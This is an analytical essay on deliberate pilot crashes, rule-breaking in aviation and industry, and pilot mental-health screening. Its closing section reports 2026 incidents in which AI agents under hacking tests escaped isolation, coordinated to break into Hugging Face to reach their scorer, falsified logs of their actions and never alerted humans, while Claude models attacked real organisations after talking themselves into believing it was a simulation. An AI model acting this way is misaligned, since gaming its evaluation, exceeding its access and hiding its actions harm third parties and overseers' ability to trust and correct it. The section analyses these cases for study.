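All 16 suicides in Johnson and colleagues' series were by male pilots in general aviation. Fifteen of them deliberately crashed an aircraft with nobody else in it, and the other jumped out during a training flight. In the next decade's series, seven of the eight pilots were alone. One of these seven flew into a tax office and killed an employee there. The eighth pilot, a student in a custody dispute, crashed into his former mother-in-law's house with his child aboard. In *Suicide by Aircraft*, Bills, Grabowski and Li (2005) found that suicides were much less likely than other crashes to involve a second occupant.

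Kenedi and colleagues found relationship problems in 26 of the 60 suicidal pilots for whom they had enough background information, and legal or financial problems in 21 of 59. About 36 per cent had a history of mental illness or traces of antidepressants in their blood. As with the airline pilots, these figures cannot show how much such problems raise the risk.

American general aviation had 1.65 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 1995, including illegal acts, according to the NTSB's table. If 0.33 per cent of those accidents were suicides, there was about one suicide for every 18 million hours. This estimate is rough because the 0.33 per cent share comes from 20 years of accidents and the accident rate from only one, but it allows a comparison with the airlines.

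### Airliners with passengers aboard

In intersec's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2023), transport security researchers Brian Michael Jenkins and Bruce Butterworth counted six deliberate crashes by pilots in more than a billion commercial flights over 40 years. The crashes were the Japan Airlines flight of 1982, the Royal Air Maroc flight of 1994, SilkAir 185, EgyptAir 990, LAM 470 and Germanwings 9525. Together they killed 572 people.

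Kenedi and colleagues had listed the same six, but marked the Moroccan, SilkAir and EgyptAir crashes as only "probable". They did not include cases in which a pilot took an airliner with no passengers aboard. In 1999, for example, an Air Botswana captain who had lost his medical clearance stole a turboprop and crashed it into two parked aircraft, killing himself. Such a crash belongs in a count of airliners destroyed by their pilots, though it is not a murder-suicide.

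The figure of a billion flights is rounded but plausible. Jenkins and Butterworth cite an IATA estimate of 601 million flights from 2004 to June 2022, and Kenedi and colleagues give 18 million for 1998. If 1998 was roughly typical of the two decades before 2004, those decades add about 400 million.

Six crashes in a billion flights is about one per 170 million flights. If an average flight lasts two hours, that is one crash in about 340 million hours, so deliberate crashes were nearly 20 times rarer per hour on airliners than in American general aviation. The airline figure leaves out pilots who flew alone, and airline pilots are rarely alone for long.

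With so few events, luck has a large effect on the estimate. Suppose the true rate really was six per billion flights, and that someone could rerun the 40 years many times. Some reruns would have three crashes and others nine. If crashes occur independently and at a steady rate, the Poisson formula gives the probability of exactly *k* crashes when the expected number is λ:

P(*k*) = λ^*k* × e^(−λ) ÷ *k*!

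With λ = 6, the chance of exactly six crashes is about 16 per cent, and the chance of either at most three or at least nine is about 30 per cent.

The six crashes give a 95 per cent interval for the true rate of 2.2 to 13.1 crashes per billion flights, or from one in about 450 million flights to one in about 77 million. At the lower rate, the chance of six or more crashes would have been 2.5 per cent, and at the higher rate, the chance of six or fewer would have been the same.

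There were more than 36.5 million commercial flights in 2014. At that level of traffic, the central estimate means one deliberate crash about every four and a half years, and the interval ranges from one every 12 years to one every two. At the central rate, about four years in five would pass without such a crash.

The Poisson interval accounts only for chance, and some of the six crashes may not have been deliberate. Excluding SilkAir 185 and EgyptAir 990, whose lead investigators did not establish intent, leaves four, or one in 250 million flights. Adding Malaysia Airlines 370, China Eastern 5735 and Air India 171 to the original six makes nine, or about one in 110 million (ignoring flights since early 2023). Both rates are well inside the interval, so the disputed cases add less uncertainty to the rate per flight than the small number of events does.

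### Deaths and the disputed crashes

The death count depends much more than the crash count on which crashes an analyst accepts as deliberate, because one large aircraft can carry more people than several small ones. In a 2022 report carried by Insurance Journal, Bloomberg counted 554 deaths in four crashes since 2013, provided investigators confirmed that the crash of China Eastern 5735 was deliberate. The total also includes Malaysia Airlines 370, whose cause is undetermined.

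Bloomberg compared the 554 deaths with 1,745 from pilot error, mechanical failure and other causes on Western-built jets. The 1,745 deaths occurred from 2012 through 2021, so a share for the same period excludes the 132 deaths in the China Eastern crash of March 2022. The share caused deliberately by pilots would then be 422 ÷ (422 + 1,745), or 19.5 per cent, rather than the 24 per cent obtained by including China Eastern. If Malaysia Airlines 370 is also left out, the share falls to 9.5 per cent.

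| Crashes accepted as deliberate since 2013 | Deaths | Share of deaths, 2012–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| LAM 470 and Germanwings 9525 | 183 | 9.5% |
| Also China Eastern 5735 | 315 | 9.5% (crash falls outside the period) |
| Also Malaysia Airlines 370 | 554 | 19.5% |
| Also Air India 171, if investigators so found | 814 | 19.5% (crash falls outside the period) |

The total ranges from 183 to 814 deaths, depending on whether it includes three crashes without an established cause. The Air India figure includes 19 people killed on the ground. The last row shows only how much a finding of intent would change the total.

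Jenkins and Butterworth calculate that pilot murder-suicides killed an average of about 95 people each, compared with 28.5 for each bombing attempt against an airliner since 1980. However, their 52 bombings include failed attempts, while the pilot cases are all crashes. A fair comparison would either include pilots whom colleagues stopped in time or leave out bombs that did little damage.

### Why the share can rise at a steady rate

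Bloomberg reported that intentional crashes made up a growing share of airline deaths. Much of that growth occurred because other kinds of crash became rarer. According to Bloomberg, 5,005 people died on Western-built jets from 2001 through 2010, and 1,858 in the following decade.

If deliberate crashes had killed 180 people in each decade, their share of deaths would have risen from 3.5 per cent (180 ÷ 5,185) to 8.8 per cent (180 ÷ 2,038), even though they killed no more people in the second decade than in the first. If flights had also increased while the rate of deliberate crashes per flight stayed the same, the number of deliberate crashes would have risen, and their share of deaths would have risen further. Laukkala and colleagues make the same point about counts of crashes.

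Deliberate crashes are a larger share of airline crashes than of accidents in small aircraft because airlines have eliminated so many of the other causes. Jenkins and Butterworth report that fatal airline crashes fell from 226 in the 1970s to 49 in the 2010s. LAM 470 and Germanwings 9525 would be about 4 per cent of those 49, more than ten times the American share of 0.33 per cent. Deliberate crashes are still far rarer per hour flown on airliners than in small aircraft.

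The rate per flight or per hour is therefore the right measure of how often pilots crash on purpose. The share of crashes or deaths instead measures how much safer flying would become if no pilot did this.

### Whether the rate has changed

Jenkins and Butterworth describe pilot murder-suicides as increasing because five of the six crashes occurred from 1992 onward. But that period covers about three quarters of the years they studied and more than three quarters of the flights. If the rate per flight were constant, about five of the six crashes should fall in that period.

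The rate of deliberate crashes per flight may have fallen. Four of the six crashes happened between 1982 and 1999, when there were fewer than 400 million flights. The other two, LAM 470 and Germanwings 9525, happened between 2004 and June 2022, when there were 601 million. If Malaysia Airlines 370 and China Eastern 5735 were also deliberate, the later period had four, or one in 150 million flights, which is still a lower rate than before 2000. However, with so few crashes, a constant rate could easily have produced either pattern.

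No airline crash on the list occurred between EgyptAir 990 in October 1999 and LAM 470 in November 2013. If traffic grew steadily from the 1998 figure to the 2014 one, 13 calendar years without a case had about a 12 per cent chance at the long-run rate. The gap could therefore have arisen by chance, though an analyst in 2012 might reasonably have thought that stronger cockpit doors or better medical checks had ended the problem. Three crashes with proven or suspected intent then followed in 16 months, which might have persuaded the same analyst that the danger was rising sharply.

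The American series contain more cases but have similar limits. Lewis and colleagues concluded that suicides by aircraft had declined, because the number fell from 16 in the earlier decade to eight in the later one. If the true annual rate had not changed, a split at least that uneven would occur about 15 per cent of the time. The NTSB also considered suicide in five other accidents from the later decade but did not find enough evidence. Counting those five would raise the later decade's share from 0.29 to 0.47 per cent, slightly above the earlier decade's 0.44.

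Two studies looked for copycat crashes. In one, Laukkala and colleagues found that the share of fatal American air accidents that were suicides was 1.4 times as high in the two years after the Germanwings crash as in the five years before. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.3 to 4.2, so the true change could have been anything from a fall of about two thirds to a fourfold rise. They attributed the difference to normal variation.

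Vuorio, Laukkala and colleagues (2018), in *Aircraft-Assisted Pilot Suicides in the General Aviation Increased for One-Year Period*, found a stronger result for the year after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Four of 337 fatal accidents were suicides, compared with six of 1,861 in the previous five years. The ratio is 3.68, but the lower end of its confidence interval is 1.04, barely above no change. With one fewer suicide, the result would almost certainly not have been statistically significant. In the following year, three of 375 fatal accidents were suicides, and the increase was not significant. Three of the four pilots in the first year crashed within two days in January 2002, nearly four months after the attacks, so the timing is only weak evidence that they were responding to the attacks.

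### Missed cases

Most researchers think the American counts are too low. Vuorio and colleagues called their 0.33 per cent a likely underestimate and a minimum, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Suicide by Airplane*. When a lone pilot deliberately dives into a hillside, the wreckage may look much like that of an accident, and small aircraft seldom carry flight recorders. The 2018 study of the period around September 2001 counted only fatal crashes that the NTSB had attributed to a pilot's suicide. Searching the agency's database for "suicide" produced 23 fatal accidents, of which the researchers kept 14. Four of the rejected cases had no determined cause.

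Suicide notes offer a rough way to estimate how many pilot suicides investigators miss. Bills and colleagues studied 37 pilot suicides and found that 51 per cent of the pilots had left a note. Kenedi and colleagues report that only 15 to 38 per cent of people in the general population who die by suicide leave one. They suggest that investigators may too readily rule out suicide when they find no note. If pilots who die by suicide leave notes as often as other people who do, and investigators identified every case with a note, the about 19 notes in the study would imply between 50 and 127 suicides instead of 37.

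Either assumption could be wrong. A pilot who plans a crash may be more likely to write a note than one who acts on impulse, but a pilot who wants his family to receive insurance money has a reason to leave nothing in writing.

Kenedi and colleagues also suggested that confirmed suicides might be less than a third of the true American number. They based this on Cullen's British series, in which three of ten cases were definite. But the other seven were only possible suicides, and if some were accidents, the estimate is too high. *Commercial Aircraft-Assisted Suicide Accident Investigations Re-Visited* (2023) cites a Swedish study in which fuller inquiries into drivers' lives raised the number of suicides among road deaths by 63 per cent. Applying this smaller increase would bring the American share to about 0.54 per cent, though nobody has made such inquiries into a comparable set of air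 crashes.

### Press attributions and repeated figures

Counts of airline cases can also be too high, because journalists often report that a crash was deliberate before investigators have published a cause. Bloomberg based its account of China Eastern 5735 on a person familiar with the investigation and made clear that the finding was preliminary. Repeating the total of 554 without that caveat treats an anonymous source's account as a confirmed murder-suicide. Jenkins and Butterworth gave totals with and without this crash, but they described the SilkAir captain's act as deliberate without mentioning that Indonesia's investigators had not reached that conclusion.

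Broad categories can have a similar effect. MPR News' *Malicious acts cause more airline deaths than accidents* reported FlightGlobal figures of 374 malicious deaths and 161 accidental ones in 2015. Of the 374, 150 died on the Germanwings flight and the rest in the suspected bombing of a Russian airliner. The 2014 figure of 537 malicious deaths combined those on Malaysia Airlines 370 with those on an airliner shot down by a missile over Ukraine. Investigators had not attributed any of these 537 deaths to a pilot.

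*Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster* and the 2023 paper on airline crashes both repeat the figure of 24 suicides in 7,244 accidents. They do not independently confirm it, because the figure comes from a single set of cases that ends in 2012. The 2023 paper also misstates the period as 1993 to 2021.

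## Rule-breaking and suicidal thoughts among operators in ordinary service

Rule-breaking and suicidal thoughts are both far more common than the disasters they sometimes precede. Researchers have watched crews break rules on thousands of routine flights, and pilots have described their mental health in anonymous surveys. Investigators need this evidence because accident files cover only the flights and shifts that went wrong. When they learn that a crew skipped a checklist or a pilot was depressed before a crash, they also need to know how often flights with skipped checklists or depressed pilots land safely.

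### Observers in the cockpit

Airlines can measure rule-breaking with a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA). A trained observer sits in a spare cockpit seat during a scheduled flight and records the hazards the crew face, the errors they make and how they handle both. Crews take part voluntarily, and their employer may not punish them for what the observer sees. The FAA's guidance on these audits, *AC 120-90* (2006), compares them to an annual medical check-up.

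In *Models of Threat, Error, and CRM in Flight Operations*, Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm (1999) sorted crew errors at three airlines into five types. One type was violations, which they labelled "intentional noncompliance", such as deliberately omitting a required briefing. At one airline, violations made up 17 per cent of the errors in one fleet and 53 per cent in another. The differences between fleets and airlines were so large that Helmreich and colleagues warned against treating their figures as industry norms.

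Between 7 and 25 per cent of all errors, depending on the airline, had consequences. These were usually modest, since the audits count an error as consequential if it led to another error or put the aircraft in a riskier state, such as an unstable approach to the runway.

A much larger archive gives similar results. James Klinect, who runs The LOSA Collaborative, described more than 20,000 observations from over 70 airlines at a 2013 safety conference. *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports that observers recorded at least one violation on 49 per cent of the flights. Typical examples were running a checklist from memory, leaving out altitude callouts and starting taxi duties while still on the runway. About 20 per cent of the violations were "mismanaged", which Klinect later clarified means they had a bad outcome, regardless of how the crew responded.

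The US Air Force's transport arm, Air Mobility Command, found much the same in 700 observations from 2019 to 2023. In *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety*, Cord and Powell (2024) reported a violation on 40 per cent of flights. On 10 per cent of flights, the crew failed to notice or correct a violation, but such violations rarely reduced the safety margin.

Fatal crashes are rarer still. There were about 36.5 million commercial flights in 2014, and about five fatal airline crashes a year in that decade. If half of all flights include a violation, at most about one in 3.6 million of those flights ends in a fatal crash, even if every crash involved a violation.

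Observers infer intent from what the crew say and do. Some crews discuss breaking a procedure in front of the observer. If a pilot misses the same callout four or five times in one phase of flight, the observer records a single violation. Some of these pilots may just be forgetful, which would inflate the count of violations, but crews probably also follow procedures more closely when someone is watching, so the count could be too low.

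Klinect's data also suggest that violations and errors occur together. Crews made an average of 2.1 unintentional errors on flights without a violation, 3.9 on flights with one, and 7.5 on flights with two or more. The number of outside hazards was about the same in each group, so harder flights do not easily explain the difference. The pattern fits the idea that a violation leaves less room for the next error. But a careless or tired crew might do more of both, and counting repeated omissions as violations would also create some of the link. Comparing the same crews on flights with and without violations could help separate these explanations.

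### Reasons for breaking rules

Observers on the railways and in the chemical industry have also found violations in ordinary work. In a 1998 study of freight yards, the psychologist Rebecca Lawton, one of Hudson's co-authors, listed violations by shunters and other ground staff, such as staying between vehicles while asking the driver to move them. She matched these to possible reasons, including time pressure and heavy workload, and attributed the violations to a mix of working conditions, group norms and individual differences.

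In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, Reason describes a survey of about 4,000 people at a petrochemical plant in north-west England. Only 58 per cent said they had the procedures open in front of them while doing a job. Fifty-six per cent of operators and 51 per cent of managers used "black books", private notes on how to do the work that new members of a group inherited from their colleagues. Workers explained that they preferred to trust their own skill, assumed they knew what the procedure contained, or did not know it existed. Some said the job would never get done if they followed the procedure to the letter.

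Busby and Iszatt-White, in *Rationalizing Violation*, describe a literature sharply divided between those who see rule-breaking as dangerous disorder and those who see it as a reasonable way of getting by. Helmreich and colleagues thought that frequent violations could indicate complacent crews or badly designed procedures, and most likely both. They recommended that airlines stop punishing errors but did not extend this to violations. Cord and Powell put more emphasis on the procedures, reporting that Air Mobility Command used its observations to simplify checklists, improve aircraft systems and change procedures.

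The petrochemical survey supports fixing procedures before punishing operators more strictly, at least for routine violations. If half the managers also use unofficial instructions, stricter punishment will not make the official ones easier to use.

### Violations in accident reports

Several researchers have used the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) to count violations in accidents. This coding scheme is based on Reason's distinction between errors and violations, and it also has categories for working conditions, supervision and management.

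*Human Error and Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Shappell, Detwiler and colleagues, 2006) applied HFACS to American accidents from 1990 to 2002. It started with 1,516 accidents, excluding those with undetermined causes and those due to sabotage, suicide or other crimes. In 1,020 of them, the NTSB had named an error by the crew or their supervisors. Six flight instructors coded the causes. At least two worked independently on each accident, and they agreed more than 85 per cent of the time.

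The study found a violation in 236 of the 1,020 accidents, or 23.1 per cent. The share was 17.1 per cent for air carriers and 24.4 per cent for commuter and air taxi operators, a difference that was not statistically significant. Violations appeared in about 16 per cent of all 1,516 accidents.

| Source | What was examined | Share with at least one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Werfelman | Over 20,000 routine airline flights | 49% |
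| Cord and Powell | 700 routine military transport flights | 40% |
| Shappell and colleagues | 181 air carrier accidents involving crew or supervisory error | 17.1% |
| Shappell and colleagues | 839 commuter and air taxi accidents involving crew or supervisory error | 24.4% |

These figures probably differ because the researchers counted different things, not because crews who break rules have fewer accidents. A LOSA observer records every violation, however trivial. The NTSB names only those it considers to have contributed to an accident, and Shappell and colleagues told their coders not to add any others. Nobody knows how many crews in the accidents where no violation was named had also broken minor rules, for example by running a checklist from memory.

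Comparing fatal and non-fatal accidents is fairer, because the same agency investigated both. Among commuter accidents, the odds of a violation were about three times as high in fatal accidents as in non-fatal ones. *Unsafe Acts* (Darby, 2012) reports that accidents with violations were also the deadliest in a study of serious accidents in Alaska.

Much of the difference in commuter accidents comes from pilots who were flying by sight and knowingly continued into cloud or poor visibility, where they needed to fly by instruments. This accounted for nearly a third of the violations in fatal commuter accidents, while skipped checklists were among the most common violations in non-fatal accidents. A single category for violations therefore combines acts with very different risks of death.

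### Hindsight and the missing comparison

Suppose that crews commit a violation on 49 per cent of ordinary flights and that violations have no effect on safety. Investigators who looked as closely as a LOSA observer would still find a violation on about 49 per cent of the flights that crashed. Their reports on those flights might then describe crews who broke a rule and died soon afterwards, although the violation had nothing to do with the crash.

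To show that violations raise the risk, researchers would need to find them more often on accident flights than on ordinary ones, using the same definition. If the share on accident flights were 75 per cent, for example, the calculation would be:

(75 ÷ 49) ÷ (25 ÷ 51) ≈ 3.1

Flights with a violation would then be about three times as likely to crash as flights without one. This would not prove that the violations caused the crashes, since careless crews might crash more often for other reasons. The studies of accident files define violations differently from the studies of ordinary flights, so nobody can use their figures for this calculation.

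Selective investigation makes the problem worse. After an accident, investigators may spend months comparing the crew's actions with the rule book. Nobody does this after a safe flight, so the same shortcut is much more likely to enter the record if an accident follows it.

Hindsight also changes how people judge a violation. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open, against shipping regulations, and capsized soon afterwards. Reason thinks that its crew, like the operators at Chernobyl, had probably broken such rules before without harm. The ship had only two officers to supervise three widely separated jobs. The master assumed the doors were shut unless someone told him otherwise, and management had refused to pay for warning lights on the bridge. The open doors can easily seem reckless to someone who knows the ship capsized, but each earlier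 safe departure would have given the crew reason to think the practice was acceptable.

Employers sometimes punish a practice only after it goes wrong. *Rule breaking and its consequences*, an article on British railway history, discusses a worker dismissed after a 1911 accident. Engine cleaners were not officially allowed to move locomotives, but they did so while learning the job. The article argues that managers must have known and tolerated this because it saved money. Mascini (2005), in *The Blameworthiness of Health and Safety Rule Violations*, argues that those who tighten the rules after a disaster assume that the old rules were good and the people who broke them were wrong.

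### Anonymous surveys of pilots

Suicidal intent is harder to observe than a skipped checklist, and pilots have strong reasons to hide it. In the United States, medical examiners learn about a pilot's mental disorder only if the pilot discloses it, and a pilot who does may lose the right to fly.

*Airplane pilot mental health and suicidal thoughts* (Wu, Donnelly-McLay and colleagues, 2016) reports an anonymous online survey of airline pilots that ran from April to December 2015, starting soon after the Germanwings crash. The researchers recruited pilots through unions, airlines, newsletters and postcards, and pilots in more than 50 countries took part. Of the 3,485 who began the survey, 1,837 (52.7 per cent) finished it. The response rate among everyone invited is unknown because nobody counted how many pilots saw an invitation.

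The survey included the PHQ-9, a standard nine-question questionnaire on symptoms of depression in the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 10 or more suggests depression. Of the 1,848 pilots who answered these questions, 233 (12.6 per cent) reached that score. Only 57 participants, about 3 per cent, reported ever being diagnosed with depression.

Seventy-five pilots (4.1 per cent) reported thoughts that they would be better off dead or of hurting themselves. Most had these thoughts on "several days", and ten had them nearly every day. The share was 3.5 per cent among pilots who had flown an airline trip in the past month and 6.4 per cent among the others. The question did not ask about plans for suicide or any wish to harm passengers.

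Wu and colleagues refer to a score of 10 or more as depression, but they did not interview anyone to confirm it. In earlier studies, this cut-off had a sensitivity of 88 per cent, meaning that it detected 88 per cent of people with depression. Its specificity was also 88 per cent, so it wrongly flagged 12 per cent of people without depression. If the specificity were the same for pilots, a group in which nobody was depressed would still produce 12 per cent positive results, close to the 12.6 per cent who reached the cut-off in Wu and colleagues' study. The questionnaire may be more accurate for pilots than this, but the share with clinical depression could still be much lower than 12.6 per cent.

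The true rate could also be higher. The review *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster* suggests that severely depressed pilots were less likely to take part in the survey. But pilots with something to report may have been keener to answer, although Wu and colleagues tried to limit this by asking about many other aspects of work and health.

The same review found estimates of depression among airline pilots ranging from 1.9 to 12.6 per cent. It suggested that pilots report less depression when they can be identified because they fear for their careers. This is plausible, but the studies also differed in whom they asked and how they measured depression.

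The Aerospace Medical Association's working group on pilot mental health welcomed the 2016 survey but called the existing research insufficient in Scarpa, Sventek and colleagues' *Aerospace medical association letter to the editor* (2017). For *Mental health of airline pilots in France* (2025), Percheron, Prouvost-Keller and colleagues recruited pilots through a French union for another anonymous survey in autumn 2022. They thought pilots' mental health remained difficult to assess because pilots who answered honestly could be found unfit to fly.

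### A screening test for 100,000 pilots

An obvious response to the Germanwings crash is to test every pilot and ground those who seem dangerous. A simple calculation shows the difficulty. All the inputs are assumptions:

- An airline regulator tests 100,000 pilots once.
- One of them would at some point crash an airliner deliberately.
- The test has a sensitivity of 88 per cent and a specificity of 88 per cent for identifying that pilot.

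The last assumption is based on the PHQ-9's accuracy in detecting depression and is probably too optimistic, because predicting what someone will do years later is harder than detecting symptoms they have now.

The test has an 88 per cent chance of flagging the one dangerous pilot. It also wrongly flags 12 per cent of the other 99,999, which is about 12,000 people. The chance that a flagged pilot is the dangerous one is therefore:

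0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 12,000) ≈ 1 in 13,600

A positive result raises the probability that a pilot is dangerous from one in 100,000 to about seven in 100,000. A regulator that grounded every pilot who tested positive would remove about an eighth of the workforce and still have a 12 per cent chance of missing a dangerous pilot.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | False alarms | Chance that a flagged pilot would act |
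|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 88% | About 12,000 | 1 in 13,600 |
| 99% | 99% | About 1,000 | 1 in 1,010 |
| 99% | 99.9% | About 100 | 1 in 102 |

For a flagged pilot to be as likely as not to be dangerous, the test could wrongly flag only about one person in 100,000.

The assumption of one dangerous pilot has a limited effect on the result. Wu and colleagues give an estimate of 140,000 airline pilots worldwide. If careers last 30 years and a pilot deliberately crashes an airliner about every four and a half years, there would be nearly seven such crashes per 140,000 careers, or about five per 100,000. Assuming five dangerous pilots instead of one raises the chance that a flagged pilot is dangerous to about one in 2,700, but still leaves about 12,000 false alarms.

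A follow-up interview with a psychiatrist would reduce the number of false alarms, to about 1,440 if the psychiatrist were as accurate as the questionnaire and made unrelated mistakes. In practice the mistakes would often coincide, since both methods depend on what the pilot chooses to disclose. If half the dangerous pilots lied convincingly to keep their jobs, the questionnaire's sensitivity would fall from 88 to 44 per cent, with no change in the number of false alarms.

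These numbers are an argument against using a questionnaire to ground pilots, but not against looking for depression in order to treat it. Depression is common, and treatment may help even pilots who would never have crashed an aircraft.

### Medical secrecy and concealment

A routine test can also miss an illness that develops between examinations, as the Germanwings co-pilot's did. The BEA concluded that neither the authorities nor his employer could have stopped him from flying that day, because no doctor, colleague or relative had told them he was ill.

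The doctor who suspected psychosis had much better evidence than a questionnaire could provide. But German regulations gave no clear guidance on when a threat to public safety outweighs a patient's right to confidentiality. BEA listed this lack of guidance among the factors that may have contributed, and recommended work on balancing confidentiality and public safety.

A duty to report every depressed pilot would, like the screening test, bring thousands of harmless people to the authorities' attention. A duty limited to cases like suspected psychosis in a working pilot would affect far fewer. Even then, some pilots might avoid seeing a doctor, so they would go untreated and the authorities would still not know about them.

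The main argument against harsh medical rules is that some pilots will conceal an illness if they expect to lose their licence and income by admitting it, as the Germanwings co-pilot did. BEA's eleven recommendations therefore also covered the financial consequences of losing a licence, pilots' use of antidepressants, and support programmes. Wu and colleagues cite research that found undeclared antidepressant use among American pilots killed in accidents. This is direct evidence of concealment, but it does not show how many of those pilots would have declared it under more lenient rules.

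Regulators have moved some way towards those rules. In 2018, Laukkala and colleagues described the American policy, which allowed specially trained medical examiners to assess pilots who wanted to keep flying while taking one of four approved antidepressants. The FAA has since approved others. In 2024, an advisory committee to the FAA recommended ways for pilots to disclose mental health problems without automatically risking their careers.

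Since February 2021, the European Union has required airlines to have pilots' psychological fitness assessed before they start flying for the airline, and to give them access to a support programme. In a typical programme, pilots can talk in confidence to a trained colleague, who can guide them towards professional help. They may tell a colleague things they would hide from an examiner who can take away their licence.

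A drawback of more lenient rules is that some pilots will be at work when their illness returns. Authorities can measure whether more pilots seek treatment, but any effect on deliberate crashes would be as hard to detect as the effect of the two-person cockpit rule.

### Predicting common and rare acts

Questionnaires can predict ordinary rule-breaking fairly well. Reason describes a study of 182 workers on a North Sea platform in which four factors accounted for 64 per cent of the variance in how much workers broke rules. These were whether workers expected to break rules, whether they saw opportunities to do so, how highly they rated their own skill, and how well the work was planned. The result is not very surprising, because someone who expects to break a rule has often broken it already. But violations were common enough for the researchers to compare workers' answers with their behaviour.

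No comparable check is possible for deliberate crashes. If 4.1 per cent of 140,000 airline pilots have thoughts of death or self-harm in a given fortnight, that is about 5,700 pilots. Deliberate crashes are so rare that nearly all pilots who report such thoughts would never cause one, even if every pilot who crashed deliberately had reported them beforehand.

A disposition can make the act several times more likely and still be a poor predictor of what any one person will do. To crash an airliner deliberately, a pilot also has to form the intention, keep it until he can act, and avoid being stopped. A questionnaire about the past two weeks covers little of this.

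## AI agents that broke rules in pursuit of a goal

Investigators of the Germanwings crash could hear the co-pilot breathing but had no record of his thoughts. An AI agent often leaves more evidence. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. It usually writes out its reasoning as it works, and developers can keep this text, called the chain of thought, along with a log of the agent's actions.

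In the summer of 2026, two AI developers and a government institute published evidence about agents that had attacked outsiders' computer systems during tests of hacking ability. The testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data. They were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must exploit that flaw to retrieve a secret string of characters. The instructions ruled out any other method.

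Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model. The company had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they found ways around both restrictions.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of the company's servers, according to OpenAI, and downloaded four private collections of code.

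The 1,200 were a small part of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched, but most agents that found the board joined the others. Of the 533 agents that had been using it for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent took part.

Early accounts left it unclear whether the agents knew they were breaking a rule. Fortune (2026) suggested in late July that they may not have considered their actions cheating. But in samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR later found that agents often recognised their behaviour as unintended, and it saw no agent conclude that the attack was part of the task. One agent wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

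There is little evidence that the agents wanted to cause damage. METR had an AI model label the motives that 100 agents expressed as they joined the attack, allowing several motives for each. Ninety-seven wanted access to the program that would score their work, or information about it. Eighty-nine wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. METR did not check these labels in detail.

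Agents had already worked out how to get the secret strings by a forbidden route, but they expected the scoring program to read the log of their work and reject any string obtained that way. The attack involved a mistake as well as a violation, because OpenAI had not set up such a check and an agent could have passed by submitting the string.

OpenAI emphasized the search for ready-made answers more. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's review told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents held back. One declined to join after judging the activity malicious, and another could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's servers but decided that doing so posed "huge ethical risks". METR found that such concerns rarely changed what an agent did.

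The agents also tried to hide what they had done. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' own actions, although all the examples METR found were small trials. In their written reasoning, agents nearly always said the purpose was to fool the automatic scorer, and seldom mentioned deceiving people. But some submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with harmless-sounding descriptions, which could have misled its staff. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

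The intrusion resembles a violation because these agents knowingly crossed a limit but did not aim to cause harm. It is closer to the case of the bilge-pipe engineers, who wanted their bonuses, than to a situational violation, which it superficially resembles. In the situational case, the British shunters who stood between moving wagons shared their employer's aim. OpenAI wanted to learn whether its models could exploit particular flaws, and a faked pass would have defeated that purpose.

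AI researchers call this kind of behaviour reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in an unintended way without doing the task properly. The comparison with a bonus is imperfect because some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn about the scorer.

### Agents told that nothing was real

After OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations during six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic does not say how many runs had a real target within reach, which would be a better measure of exposure.

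The prompts told Claude to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into other machines. They also told it that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left it connected to the internet.

If a locksmith hired to test a building's locks is sent to the wrong address and breaks into a neighbour's house, he has made a mistake. It becomes a violation if he realises whose house it is and carries on. Three Claude models reacted differently at the equivalent point.

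In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and obtained passwords and several hundred rows of data. In all four, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but this never made it stop. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic later gives this explanation for every run in which the model recognised a real system and kept going, but its detailed account supports that explanation for only two of the four.

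Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. When automatic scanners began to install the package, it took them to be part of the exercise. People can also talk themselves into a convenient mistake, and it is hard to say how much that reduces their blame.

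The third model, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after it worked out that the target was real.

Anthropic calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools). This is fair for the research model, which acted on false information and stopped when it noticed, but less convincing for Opus 4.7. Anthropic also has an interest in blaming the test set-up, much as a reactor's designers had an interest in blaming its operators. But it concedes that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour whatever it believed, and that neither company had monitored the tests well enough. It was also discussing an outside review with METR.

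The newest of the three models behaved best, which Anthropic found mildly encouraging. But the models faced different situations, and there were only six runs.

### The British institute's 122 runs

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff were comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models try to break into them. The staff deliberately gave the agents internet access to download tools, and had the developers' anti-hacking filters switched off.

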